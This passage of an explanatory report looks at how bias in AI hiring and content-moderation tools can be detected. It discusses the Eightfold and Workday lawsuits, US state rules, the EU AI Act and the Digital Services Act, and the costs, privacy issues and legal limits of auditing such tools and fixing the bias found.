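A second lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, does not require proof of unequal treatment. Filed in California in January 2026, it alleges that Eightfold's tools profile and score applicants without adequate disclosure (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The suit relies on consumer-reporting law, which gives people rights over reports that companies compile about them for lenders, landlords and employers. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see what such a report contains and dispute mistakes.

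The claims against Eightfold are also allegations, but if the courts apply these rules to its scores, applicants could learn that a score existed and challenge the information behind it. That would help someone whose profile lists the wrong job history. It would do less to expose race or gender bias, because each applicant would see only their own profile, and a profile can be accurate even if the model gives one group unfairly low scores. Still, applicants could compare what they received, and a lawyer who suspected bias could start investigating from there.

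Few people have sued over hiring software. Experts told Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that applicants often don't know when employers use it and that such cases are complex. Wright and colleagues describe an early case, which the EEOC settled in 2023, where software automatically screened out all older applicants. An explicit rule like that is easy to prove once someone finds it, as Kleinberg and colleagues would predict. A model that slightly lowers one group's scores through hundreds of proxies is much harder to expose.

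### US rules on hiring tools

The federal government has become less likely to look for this kind of bias. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to stop prioritizing the enforcement of disparate impact. The EEOC had supported Mobley's case the year before, citing guidance on algorithms that it later deleted. Applicants can still bring their own cases, because federal employment law recognizes disparate impact and an executive order can't repeal an act of Congress. But unlike federal investigators, they can't demand a company's records before they sue. With the EEOC also dropping its selection guidelines and annual workforce reports in December 2026, applicants will have less official help in finding a gap between groups.

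Several states have passed their own rules:

- **Illinois** amended its Human Rights Act from January 1, 2026. Employers must tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and may not use it in a discriminatory way, as Cunningham and Witt (2026) summarize. The amendment also forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group, which addresses the problem Evolv found with commuting distance.
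- **California**'s civil rights regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. They require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, and they make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant in a discrimination case.
- **Connecticut** has barred employers since October 1, 2026, from defending themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool. Mills reports that the state's human rights commission may take bias testing into account but does not have to. Employers must disclose more about their tools from October 2027.
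- **Colorado** passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before the original took effect. Guides to the 2024 law are therefore out of date.

California comes closest to meeting the first condition of the detectability argument because it requires employers to keep records, and an investigator can't test decisions whose records have been deleted. Connecticut's rule does more to assign responsibility than to detect bias. Employers there can't excuse a biased result by blaming the software, so they have a reason to check the software first. New York City requires employers to publish selection rates by race and gender, but the Illinois and Connecticut rules do not.

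### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies most tools that screen or evaluate job applicants as high-risk. Developers of these tools must examine their training data for possible biases and build in automatic logging. Employers must keep any logs they control for at least six months and assign people with the necessary training and authority to oversee the system.

The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, and it requires more than having a person in the loop. Developers must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, and disregard or reverse a decision. But the experiments with human reviewers suggest that being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, and a recruiter can't reverse a rejection they never see. The oversight duty also doesn't require an employer to compare how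 often its reviewers overrule the tool for men and women.

These duties do not yet apply to hiring tools. An amendment postponed their start from August 2026, the date older papers still give, to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the meantime, European employers must still follow ordinary discrimination and data protection law.

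### What the Digital Services Act requires of platforms

Moderation software falls under a different European law, the Digital Services Act, which already applies. When a platform removes a post or restricts an account, it must normally tell the user why and whether it used automation to find the content or make the decision. All but the smallest platforms also send these explanations, without personal data, to a public database. Researchers can use it to see how often a platform removes posts automatically and on what grounds, but the entries don't record the user's race or gender.

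Users in the EU can appeal to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide the appeal by automated means alone. This rules out the kind of automated rejection that the Oversight Board found in the al-Shifa case. A user who loses can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. These rights help individuals correct mistakes but do little to reveal a pattern, since users see only their own cases.

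EU rules for the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, come closer to requiring companies to look for bias. Each year these companies must assess whether their services, including their moderation systems, threaten fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination. They must then act on the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. But the law doesn't specify which groups to compare or which error rates to calculate. A platform could discuss discrimination at length without measuring how often it wrongly removes posts by Black users or pictures of women.

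Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study such risks, under procedures that took effect in October 2025. This is the most promising part of the law for detecting bias, because researchers could choose comparisons that the platform had avoided. For example, they might have people relabel a sample of removed posts and compare mistakes across dialects. But the platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets. It may also have no record of users' race, so researchers would have to infer it, which raises accuracy and privacy problems.

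The platforms' regular accuracy reports don't fill this gap, since they break mistakes down by language but not by race, gender or dialect.

### The costs and risks of looking

More demanding audits would be expensive for small employers, who might learn little from them. If a tool passes 60% of men and 48% of women, the impact ratio is 0.8, but the gap becomes statistically significant only with about 133 applicants of each sex. A company that receives 40 applications for a job could pay an auditor and still not know whether the tool is biased. Pooling data with other employers would solve the sample size problem but could hide a gap at any one of them. Requiring vendors to test each client's model and share the results would spread the cost, but employers would then depend on tests by a company with a stake in the outcome.

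Privacy is another serious objection, because auditors can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Many applicants don't want to state their race, and some have good reason. Wright and colleagues cite research showing that employers' diversity statements can encourage minority applicants to reveal information that then leads to discrimination against them. An employer can reduce this risk by giving demographic data only to the auditor, not to recruiters or the scoring model. The EU's AI Act allows developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Even well-protected data can leak, but collecting none makes bias harder to detect, as the missing age data in the Workday case shows.

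An employer that finds a gap between groups has to fix it without breaking the law. Since 1991, US law has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different pass marks, because of race or sex. This rules out the most obvious fix, which is to add points for the group that does worse or lower its pass mark. Someone who would have passed under a common pass mark could sue, even if the employer made the change to correct a biased tool.

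This can prevent a useful correction, because a model sometimes has to use race as an input to offset bias in its other inputs, as in Stucchio's simulation of unfair admission tests. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point about teachers' recommendation letters. It would also apply in hiring if former managers underrated Black employees in their references.

Employers have safer ways to respond to a gap between groups. They can drop a feature that doesn't measure what the job requires, train the model on a better outcome or choose an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, then apply the new model to everyone in the same way. The law is less settled on how far a developer may use race or gender to train a model that doesn't use either to score applicants. An employer unsure of the law may prefer not to look for a gap, because measuring one creates evidence against the employer before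 it knows whether it can legally fix the problem.
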